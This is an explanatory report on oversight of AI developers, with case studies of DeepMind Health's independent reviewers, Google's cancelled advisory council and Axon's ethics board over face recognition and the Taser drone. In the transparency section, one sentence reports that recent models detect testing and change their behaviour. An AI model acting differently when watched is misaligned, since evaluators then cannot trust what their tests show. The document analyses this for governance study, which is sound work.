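# Accountability and oversight in AI development: what published case studies show

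## What accountability and oversight mean, and how to read a case study

A company that builds an AI system decides what to train it on, which dangers to test for, when to release it and who to sell it to. Accountability and oversight in AI development are the arrangements through which other people check those decisions. The checker may be an ethics board (a standing panel that advises a company on the ethics of its products), an internal review office, an auditor, a nonprofit board, an external evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its claims about risk), a regulator or a court. Some of these bodies can stop a product, while others can only give an opinion.

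In a 2020 study covered by VentureBeat, Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, distinguished three stages in the move from AI ethics principles to practice. From 2016, companies and governments released about 85 ethics principles. Agreement then formed around themes such as privacy and human control. From 2019, organisations began trying to put the principles into practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems still face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

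### Accountability, oversight and transparency

In everyday speech, "accountable" is a compliment, close to "responsible" or "open". In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this sense accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can hold another to account. Of the two, an outsider can check only for the mechanism.

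*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a manager, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Giving an account therefore has three stages: informing, debating and judging.

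Any of the three can be missing. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) looks for them in several existing regimes. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices has all three: manufacturers submit evidence before sale and report harms afterwards, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, does much worse. Its method is a trade secret, and there is no structured forum where the developer must explain the tool's errors.

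Bovens requires the last element, consequences, but defines it broadly. A penalty must be possible, even if none follows. It can be a fine, a veto or bad publicity, and it can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman exposes mismanagement, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An external evaluator with no power over a release can therefore still be part of an accountability relation, provided its findings reach a regulator, a board or a public that can act on them.

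The duty to answer can come from law or from the actor's own choice, as with a voluntary audit. Bovens calls the relation vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor and horizontal when it has none. Auditors and ombudsmen usually fall in between because they have few powers of their own but have the backing of a minister or parliament. AI developers that let outsiders see non-public material have mostly done so by choice. According to Brundage and colleagues, these developers typically use custom contracts whose terms are rarely public.

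Oversight, the broader term, means watching and checking a developer's decisions, with or without the power to change them. A reviewer who reads every launch plan exercises oversight, but if the product team doesn't have to explain itself to the reviewer and faces no consequences for a bad explanation, nobody is accountable. Bovens similarly distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, budgets and laws steer conduct in advance, whereas accountability means having to give reasons for it afterward. He admits that the distinction isn't sharp, because people who expect awkward questions later tend to adjust their plans now.

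Transparency, the publication of information, is a precondition for accountability and is often mistaken for it. Bovens distinguishes the two because publishing something does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. Brundage and colleagues add that, in AI, many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and the rest take expertise to interpret. They also note that readers of a published test result rarely learn whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Rost adds that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not establish how it will act.

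### Place, timing and force

Checks on developers differ in where the overseers sit, when they act and how much force their view carries.

An inside body is part of the company it checks. The World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021) describes one, IBM's AI ethics board, which works under Francesca Rossi, who joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer. An outside body is separate from the company, like the Oversight Board that Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts.

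Some overseers act before a decision takes effect. The collection in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) includes a mental-health triage tool that could not go live until a project board, a clinical and operational design authority and a technical designer had all signed off. The Oversight Board acts afterwards, on posts that Meta has already left up or taken down.

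Oversight bodies have different degrees of power, from giving advice to vetoing a decision. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a study of the software company Salesforce, describes an Ethical Use Advisory Council of employees, executives and outside experts that advises the co-chief executives, who make the decisions. The sign-off on the triage tool is a veto, because the tool can't be used without it. One body can hold both kinds of power. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board made more than 200 binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms and more than 300 recommendations that Meta was free to decline. An outside body's binding power may therefore apply only to a narrow range of decisions.

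### Six questions for every case

Labels such as "independent board" or "external audit" tell a reader little about who can do what. Rost's remedy is to put the same six questions, drawn from political theory, to six arrangements. The method, which political scientists call structured, focused comparison, lets a critic trace a disagreement to a particular answer about a particular institution. For checks on the decisions of AI developers, more concrete questions serve better:

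1. Who appoints and pays the overseers? Independence means freedom from the developer's control over appointment, pay, continued access and reputation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two sides. Yoshino and Lemos ask for irrevocable funding and fixed terms, with removal only for cause.
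2. What may they see? Access can cover documents, staff, data, internal systems and unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. On the lowest, auditors lean heavily on what the company tells them; on the highest, they could rule out serious deception. In January 2026 the upper two levels were not yet feasible.
3. What can they stop? A decision right is formal power to approve, delay or halt a project, a training run or a release. An overseer without one depends on persuasion.
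4. May they publish? A publication right lets overseers release findings without the developer's approval. Redaction, the removal of information at the developer's demand, limits that right, and so does control over timing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.
5. Who can change or end the arrangement? A company that creates a board by its own decision can usually dissolve it the same way. A contract, a charter or a statute makes that harder.
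6. What did it change in fact? The answer should name a decision, a date and some evidence that the company would otherwise have acted differently.

Salesforce's council does poorly on most of these questions. The company invites the outside members and pays them. The World Economic Forum's study says everyone understands that this pay should not affect their willingness to criticise, but that is only an assurance. Members consider the topics that Salesforce's own ethics office brings to them, and they cannot block anything. The study does give a specific answer to the sixth question, crediting the council's process with a rule that forbids customers from selling assault weapons to individuals online through Salesforce's platform.

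### What counts as working

To compare cases, this report counts an oversight arrangement as working if it meets four conditions. First, the overseers found something. Second, their finding changed a decision that the company had a commercial reason to keep. Third, the arrangement survived the resulting pressure. Fourth, outsiders could verify all of this without relying on the company's word.

The second condition matters most. A company doesn't need an overseer to persuade it to make a profitable choice, so agreement on easy matters is poor evidence of influence. The third is needed because an overseer that raises one serious objection may not get to raise another. Without the fourth, readers can't tell an arrangement that works from one that is only described well in a press release.

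The four conditions are a severe test, and they fit the constitutional view of accountability best, one of three that Bovens describes. On that view, accountability curbs the abuse of power, which takes overseers with enough investigative power to uncover wrongdoing and sanctions strong enough to deter it. On the democratic view, accountability lets citizens control those who govern them. On the learning view, it gives an organisation feedback so that it performs better. A board that helped engineers build a safer product without ever clashing with them would succeed on the learning view but fail this test. The severity is justified because a developer's interests can conflict with the public's, and a check should still hold when they do.

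The Salesforce rule on weapons partly passes. Salesforce turns away potential business under it, and the rule is in a public policy. But outsiders cannot verify the council's part in it, because Salesforce employees helped to write the account of that role. The Oversight Board's record has a similar weakness. Yoshino and Lemos, both Board members, report that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the Board's recommendations, in whole or in part. That figure comes from the Board itself, and it does not separate recommendations that required Meta to give something up from those it would have accepted anyway.

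### The limits of case studies as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from case studies, and the first thing to check in one is who wrote it and with whose help. Cussins Newman's Berkeley study covers Microsoft's internal ethics committee, OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in stages, and the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Forty-two countries signed up to those principles in 2019. The study draws partly on interviews with leaders of the organisations concerned, which provided previously unpublished detail about how Microsoft's committee worked but also meant that people with a stake in a good verdict supplied part of the evidence. Still, Cussins Newman cautioned, according to VentureBeat, that each approach may not be an ideal model for others to copy.

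The World Economic Forum, which brings companies and governments together on policy questions, has closer ties to the companies it studies. Its *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021) began a series of company studies with one on Microsoft, followed by studies of IBM and Salesforce. The Forum wrote them with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. Two of the Salesforce study's four lead authors worked on the Salesforce team that the study describes. Salesforce reports that Microsoft was an early participant in the Forum's wider project, and that Salesforce paid two full-time employees to lead it. One of them, Daniel Lim, also co-wrote the Forum's summary of the Microsoft study.

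That summary, by Green and Lim (2021) in *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech*, reports one systematic comparison of Microsoft's practices with a list of best practices, which found that Microsoft had adopted, or begun to adopt, most of them. The Markkula Center, which co-authored the study, supplied the list. Because the list covers procedures, a company could score well on it without ever having changed a decision.

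Commentary on the series is not always independent either. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab called the IBM study "independent", although the Forum's summary lists a Notre Dame–IBM ethics lab among IBM's partnerships. Ganapini (2021) summarised the same study in *Responsible Use of Technology* and disclosed that she was working with an IBM research team under Rossi.

Company-assisted studies can still be accurate, and they are often the only source for how a committee is staffed or where its advice goes. They are most believable where they report something unflattering. For example, the statement that Salesforce's co-chief executives keep the final say is more credible than praise for the council.

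Selection can also skew a set of case studies, even when each one is written honestly. The Forum chose companies that had, in its words, made "meaningful contributions and progress in technology ethics", and it invited others "wishing to share their stories". A company with an embarrassing story has little reason to accept. Fabric, the repository that contains the triage tool, had no corporate sponsor but had the same problem. Jorgensen and colleagues sent more than 80 invitations over five months, largely through their own networks, and ended with 20 uses of AI in fields such as healthcare, insurance and local government. They interviewed practitioners for about 45 minutes each, worked with them to diagram every workflow, and gave them the written summary to approve.

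Fabric is useful for seeing how organisations say they supervise AI. In four of the 20 systems, no human could change the final output, and all four came under legal regulation. In seven, a person led the work and the AI only assisted. But the researchers say they could not verify what practitioners told them, and that the repository alone cannot show whether the oversight was effective. Most of the organisations were using AI rather than developing the most capable models, so Fabric provides only indirect evidence about developers.

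Case studies also lack a comparison group. If a company with an ethics board turns down a contract, nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the board. Comparing it with other companies is of limited help, because companies differ in too many ways at once. Rost acknowledges this problem in his own sample, where the most capable AI systems also have the weakest institutions around them. Capable systems may be inherently harder to oversee, or the laboratories may have designed weak commitments for themselves. The six cases fit either explanation, and one analyst assigned all the ratings, so Rost offers his patterns as hypotheses. A single case is stronger evidence when the record shows what the company planned before the overseers spoke and what it did afterwards.

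The hardest cases to read are those in which nothing visible happened. Managers who expect a refusal may drop a project before anyone writes it down, and Bovens counts this kind of anticipation among accountability's effects. Overseers who win an argument in private may also have good reason not to publicize it. Wright (2020), reviewing the Berkeley study in *Research summary*, observes that Microsoft's committee never published an official objection to a disputed military contract and that its true impact was "still to be seen". Companies like to describe their successes, and public quarrels and resignations make news, so the published record probably overstates both success and failure. Silence could mean that managers fear an overseer or that they ignore it. Minutes, drafts from before and after a review, and testimony from staff who lost the argument could show which is true, but nearly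 all of that evidence is held inside the company.

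## DeepMind Health and Google: two outside panels

The DeepMind Health Independent Reviewers were nine outsiders who checked the London AI company DeepMind's work with British hospitals from 2016 to 2018. The public record of their work is unusually full. It includes their two annual reports, several of the expert studies behind them, and DeepMind's replies. Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, announced its own outside panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019. It closed the council nine days later, before the members had met.

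### The Royal Free agreement

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), in July 2015, after the trust's doctors approached the company. The project produced Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests point to acute kidney injury, sudden damage that causes few symptoms at first. At this stage, Streams displayed alerts from a standard NHS formula and used no AI. To test the app, the hospital sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records for 1.6 million patients. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) dates the transfer to October and November 2015 and notes that the hospital had signed the original agreement with Google UK.

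The magazine New Scientist criticised DeepMind's agreement with the hospital in April 2016, and the two parties replaced it with a fuller one that November. In March 2017, Powles and Hodson (2017), a legal researcher and a journalist, argued in a longer critique, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, that the collaboration had lacked clarity and openness. They wanted more regulation of deals between public bodies and technology firms, according to a summary by the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law (2017).

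In early July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act by handing over the records for testing. According to a news report carried by MacSurfer, she said patients would not have reasonably expected that use. The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally the data controller, the party that decides how to use the records. DeepMind was a data processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. DeepMind still accepted some blame in a statement that the reviewers later reprinted, admitting that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data.

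### How the reviewers worked

Sources disagree about when and why DeepMind formed the panel. DeepMind (2017) said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", and the reviewers date the panel's announcement to the launch of the health unit in February 2016. But according to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, DeepMind asked people to join in June 2016, in response to criticism. The two dates could both be right if DeepMind announced the panel in February and recruited its members in June, but then its claim about the invitations would be wrong, because New Scientist had published its story in April.

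Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran the health unit, picked the panel's members himself. He wrote in its first report that he had decided which fields he needed, then looked for leading people in each who "could be angry and critical". He had not known any of them before. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, whom the other members elected as chair.

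The reviewers were unpaid at first, which they regarded as a sign of independence. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although DeepMind's lawyers took some persuading. They could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and had no say in whom they hired. When they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. Their only fixed duty was to publish an annual report.

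The budget meant they didn't have to rely on DeepMind's description of its own work. They admitted they lacked the expertise to test the software, so they asked three security firms for quotes and hired one, First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks on the app, the servers and the data centre and found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. Peter Wainman, a lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve, read the unredacted contracts and could ask DeepMind for more documents. Medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for specialist doctors, advised on who should judge the clinical value of each project. Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy, reviewed how Streams would work on a ward and found, among other things, that clinicians couldn't use the touchscreen in surgical gloves.

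### What the 2017 report changed

*Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) dates the panel's first report to 5 July 2017, within days of the Commissioner's ruling. Wainman had concluded that DeepMind acted only as a data processor, and he found no evidence that it had violated its contracts or breached confidence. IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* contrasted this finding with the Commissioner's, but the two are compatible because she had ruled on the hospital's conduct and he had advised on DeepMind's.

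The panel had no authority to examine the Royal Free, and it declined to comment further once its lawyer had concluded that the legal duty lay with the hospital. The most serious failure in DeepMind's health work therefore fell largely outside the panel's remit, and a public regulator had to establish it. The regulator could also insist on a follow-up. King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, reported that the Royal Free had promised the regulator it would commission an outside audit of its data arrangements with DeepMind. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful but needed some improvements.

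The reviewers criticised DeepMind for the lack of clarity in the original agreement, for not grasping how hard it is to introduce a new system across hospitals, and for doing too little to explain its relationship with Google to the public. They recommended that the company publish all future public-sector contracts with few or no redactions, deal with every vulnerability, consult the royal colleges early, and urgently draw up a plan for engaging the public.

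DeepMind agreed to most of this in its point-by-point reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017). A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked the results. DeepMind had published new contracts with hospital trusts in Taunton and Yeovil, dealt with the security faults and appointed someone to lead its information governance. It had added a lost-signal warning to Streams and put three options in place of a yes/no button, "will you see this person", which the panel's experts considered ambiguous. Public engagement had changed most, with a series of events and a standing group of more than 50 patients and carers.

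DeepMind conceded less on other points. The reviewers had asked it to consider how hospitals might use Streams data in managing staff performance or in lawsuits. It answered that it had not designed the app for performance management and that its logs would be available if a legal case required them.

Several of these changes follow the panel's written recommendations closely enough that it deserves at least part of the credit. But most required little of DeepMind. For example, it was already publishing its NHS contracts when the panel asked it to make that a firm policy. The clearest legal improvement, the new Royal Free agreement, came after the criticism in the press and eight months before the panel's first report. Neither annual report shows DeepMind giving up a product or a source of income because the reviewers objected.

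### The 2018 report and the move to Google

In their second year, the reviewers wrote 12 principles for any company working in health technology, and DeepMind agreed to let them judge it against those principles every year. Some concerned privacy and security. Others affected the company's commercial interests: it should share the benefits of patient data with the people and hospitals who supplied the data, avoid excessive profits from the public sector and promote competition.

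The reviewers then asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money. They speculated that it might earn its profits abroad, promote other Google services such as cloud storage, or be a charitable venture. DeepMind discussed its plans with the reviewers in detail but had not settled them. The reviewers were also concerned that hospitals could become locked into its systems, although they welcomed its use of open technical standards, which make it easier to switch supplier.

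The reviewers' most pointed questions were about Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind. They asked whether Alphabet could order the health unit to break its promises, and whether a new chief executive could drop them. DeepMind had made ethical commitments that went beyond the law, and the reviewers asked, "could this all be ended?" They urged DeepMind to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to specify what data could ever move to Alphabet. DeepMind's website said that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet its breast-screening project was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers saw good security reasons for that, but they wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant.

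Dominic King, who led the Streams team, replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He wrote that the business model was still in development and that DeepMind would clarify the legal frameworks binding it to follow the hospitals' instructions. He did not respond to the advice on separation from Alphabet.

Meanwhile, the panel's terms had changed, partly in DeepMind's favour. The reviewers had asked for longer appointments and for pay, because members without a supportive employer couldn't spare the time. DeepMind agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. It also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report. A joint appointment panel would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make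 the final decision. The reviewers accepted all of these terms.

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the review panel. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the panel was a structure for a UK entity and was unlikely to suit what was now a global effort (*Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app*, 2018). Powles called the move "an atrocious breach of trust". DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled all patient data, and King said that nothing would change until the hospitals consented.

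The hospitals could thus refuse to transfer to Google, a power the reviewers lacked. IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reported that one of the six hospitals involved, Yeovil, did so, saying it did not need Streams at the time. The reviewers had described the danger in print while there was still time to act, but they had no right to delay the transfer and no guarantee that their panel would survive it.

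### Google's council

Google's council arose from a dispute over Project Maven, which supplied the US Air Force with AI for analysing drone images. Thousands of Google employees protested against the project in 2018, and Google responded with a set of AI principles. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, announced the council on 26 March 2019. He told a conference that it would review projects against those principles but could not veto them, as MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) reported.

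Walker (2019) named eight members of Google's council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Bubacarr Bah, De Kai and Joanna Bryson were researchers in mathematics and AI, Alessandro Acquisti was an economist who studied privacy, and Luciano Floridi was a philosopher. William Burns was a former US diplomat, Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

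At its first meeting, the council would have spent a whole day looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition, according to *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019). Google said it had looked for people who knew things its own staff did not, who differed widely from one another, and who would speak bluntly but also listen. Bryson stressed that nobody had ever intended the council to have executive control.

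Critics objected to Gibbens because of Maven, and even more strongly to James, whose think tank had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people and took a hard line on immigration. Acquisti announced on 30 March that he would not serve. By 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter against James's appointment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of employees later reached 2,300, according to AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*. On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). In a note added to Walker's announcement, the company said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get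 outside opinions.

Google merged DeepMind with its own Brain research team in 2023. The combined company, Google DeepMind, described two internal review bodies in 2025. Two executives chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses research and projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from future systems. Because executives lead both councils, they are no substitute for the outside opinions that Google promised in 2019.

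### Why the results differed

Both companies chose their own overseers, so a difference in the independence of appointments can't explain the contrast. The kind of people they chose explains part of it. Suleyman wanted specialists in fields relevant to a hospital app, and his choices caused no comparable revolt. Google wanted a wide range of outlooks, including political ones. The employees who signed the letter thought James's public positions disqualified her, whatever she might have contributed in a meeting. They wanted people from vulnerable communities at the centre of such decisions.

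Bryson thought the protest had backfired. She believed the members would have given Google well-informed criticism, and that disadvantaged groups in particular would be less safe without it. Google cancelled the council, so her view can't be tested. But she did not defend Google's handling of the affair. DIGIT quotes her as saying she "didn't understand why there is no transparency over an ethics board".

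MIT Technology Review suggested that Google had another motive for the selection, to placate its right-wing critics. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, though the timing is only circumstantial evidence. If the suggestion is right, Google was using the membership list to send a political message, and it is not surprising that staff treated it as one.

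The DeepMind panel also came to an end, even though its membership was uncontroversial. The reviewers' task and access better explain why they produced findings at all. They examined one business unit with a handful of projects. They could read a contract, pay someone to attack a server and return a year later to see whether DeepMind had fixed the fault. Google's council was given four meetings to advise on AI across the whole company, and Walker's announcement mentioned neither a budget for experts nor access to internal documents. Piper argued, in a passage quoted by AI Business, that such boards appeared unequipped to make progress on hard questions.

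A narrow task may also make the choice of members less controversial. People can agree fairly easily on who is qualified to review a kidney app, but choosing a council on the ethics of everything Google does with AI means deciding who should speak for society. Two cases can't prove this, particularly when they also differ in country, subject and public mood.

Neither explanation accounts for why the panels ended. DeepMind ended its panel during a reorganisation and Google ended its own during a staff revolt, but each company could do so without anyone else's agreement. Google could also have replaced one member and kept the rest.

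The DeepMind reviewers clearly met only the first of the four conditions for a working arrangement, by finding real faults. They nearly met the fourth, since outsiders can read much of their evidence, but they relied on DeepMind's word for some of the later fixes. There is no sign that they overturned a decision DeepMind had a strong commercial reason to keep, and the panel did not survive. Google's council never had the chance to meet any of the four conditions.

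| Question | DeepMind Health reviewers | Google's council |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Suleyman chose the first nine. DeepMind funded their work and later agreed to pay them. | Google chose all eight. Its announcement did not mention pay. |
| What may they see? | Unredacted contracts, the app, servers and the data centre, with help from experts they hired. They could not review the hospital's conduct. | Google planned to show them a draft policy on face recognition. |
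| What can they stop? | Nothing. | Nothing. Walker ruled out a veto. |
| May they publish? | Yes, without approval. From 2018 they had to give notice of anything outside the annual report. | Google planned to publish a summary, and members could share general lessons. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | DeepMind, which ended it when the Streams team moved to Google. | Google, which ended it after nine days. |
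| What did it change in fact? | Security fixes, app design, public engagement and a firmer policy of publishing contracts. It did not prevent the move to Google. | No known decision about a product or policy. |

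## Axon: an ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, an Arizona company that sells equipment to police forces, had an outside AI Ethics Board that advised it for four years, whereas Google's 2019 council closed before its members could give any advice. In 2019 Axon followed the board's recommendation to keep face recognition off body cameras. In 2022 it announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, its electric-shock weapon, less than three weeks after the board had voted against a far smaller version of the project. Nine of the board's twelve members then resigned.

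The nine later published their own account, *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), with the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school that had staffed the board. According to the account, about 94 percent of US police agencies issue Tasers, and Axon is the country's largest producer of body cameras. Advice that changed Axon's products could therefore affect most American police forces.

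### How the board worked

Axon founded its AI ethics board in April 2018. According to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the company chose the first members, who proposed and approved later ones. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, civil rights and policing. Axon (2019) had announced three of them that March, including Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief, and Mecole Jordan, who ran an association of community and religious organisations.

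Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates whom Axon invited declined. Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* that more than 40 groups protested to the board on the day of its first meeting. In their letter, the groups argued that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable, and that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred people from the most heavily policed communities.

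Some advocates also objected to the non-disclosure agreements that members had to sign, though these were narrower than usual. Members could discuss a product freely, but only after Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product before production, the information stayed confidential. The board thought this was a fair exchange for candid answers from engineers, and reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused it information.

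Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some gave the money away or declined the meeting fee. It also gave the Policing Project $20,000 towards staffing the board. The project's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it, and his staff largely set the agenda. Axon employees could take ethical concerns to board member Tracy Ann Kosa or to a company manager outside the AI team's chain of command.

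Axon committed in writing to let board members discuss the pros and cons of any new technology with substantial ethical risks, and to talk to them before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It also promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, Biometric Update reported in 2018. The Policing Project lists three reports: one on face recognition, one on automated licence-plate readers and a review of 2020. The board had no veto, and its job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products".

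### Face recognition in 2019

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology in its first year. It sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and worked through three uses it expected to be among the less controversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Each proved harder than it looked. For example, nobody knew how often police took drivers to the station just to identify them, and many open warrants were for trivial offences.

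In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more errors on women, young people and people of color, and body cameras film moving faces in poor light. Before anyone deployed it, the board wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across groups and an open, democratic decision in each place that would use it. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop any face-matching products, whether for cameras or for its evidence-storage platform.

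Axon agreed to only part of the recommendation. In a statement quoted by Complex, Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive, said that the company would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time". He did not promise to stop research, and the company continued laboratory work on the technology. The Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* nevertheless describes Axon as having agreed to the recommendation.

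The decision still had some commercial cost, since Smith later wrote that police agencies had wanted the feature. But it was easier to give up than a product about to go on sale, because Axon wasn't ready to build it. Axon had told the board that no staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through a shift.

The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the members' advice with Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting social media data, its support for laws on licence-plate readers, and its creation of a group of community leaders to comment on products. The withdrawn tool may be better evidence of influence than the face-recognition promise, because Axon had already developed it. However, the statement gives no details, and it acknowledges that Axon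 sometimes rejected the members' advice.

### The vote on Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, its project to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. A Taser has a range of at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun. The board agreed to study only this situation, which it considered the strongest case for the device, and to consider whether Axon should run a small pilot.

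For a year, a subcommittee researched the question and the full board drew up conditions for a pilot. A human would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with policy. Police would need approval from local legislators, a condition one member opposed. Axon would publish video of each incident and disable the device for any customer who misused it. The company also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The reviewer found only three studies that addressed cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, equipping officers with Tasers raised the overall use of force by 10 percent and did not reduce the use of guns.

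In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The minority thought a trial in a few cities was justified because police shootings killed more than a thousand people a year in the United States. The majority accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice with American police. The potential customers were some 18,000 agencies of very uneven quality. Many did not enforce their own rules, and the courts often shielded officers who broke them. The majority also worried that even a careful pilot could open the market to competitors who would sell armed drones without the safeguards.

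The members knew that Axon might proceed anyway, which was one reason they had been so specific about the conditions. With Axon's agreement, they had only begun writing a public explanation of their reasons when the company acted.

### The break in June 2022

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 31 May an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say that the company would announce Taser drones as an answer to school shootings. Friedman called an emergency meeting that night. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), and he repeatedly urged Axon not to go ahead.

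Smith announced the plan on Thursday 2 June. Under it, Axon might install drones in school ceilings, and a remote operator could launch them with the help of the school's cameras. The board had discussed schools briefly but never evaluated the idea, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Members also doubted that the plan would work. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone would have to get through closed doors. Axon mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words into its press release. After heavy criticism that day, it posted the board's full response.

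Smith defended himself on Reddit on Friday. He said that the drone was still only an idea and that the board would have a say. He also said the board had no decision-making power because Axon had chosen members who were sceptical of the police. If they could govern the company, he argued, Axon would have to balance them with people more favourable to policing, which would defeat the purpose of having the board.

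WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* dates Axon's decision to pause the project to Sunday, and the nine members published their resignations on Monday 6 June. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". According to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), Axon said that it was pausing to consult more widely and that it had meant the announcement to start a conversation. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman replied that Axon's public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board". The board disbanded soon afterwards.

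Friedman and colleagues call the announcement a breach of Axon's promise to consult. One of Axon's written duties applied as soon as it was considering a risky technology, and two days' notice of a settled announcement gave the board little chance to discuss the pros and cons. Axon could answer that another duty applied only when it launched a product, which it had not done. The members were also angry about more than the drone. Nine resigned, though only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one who had supported a limited trial left too.

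### A new council and a new trial

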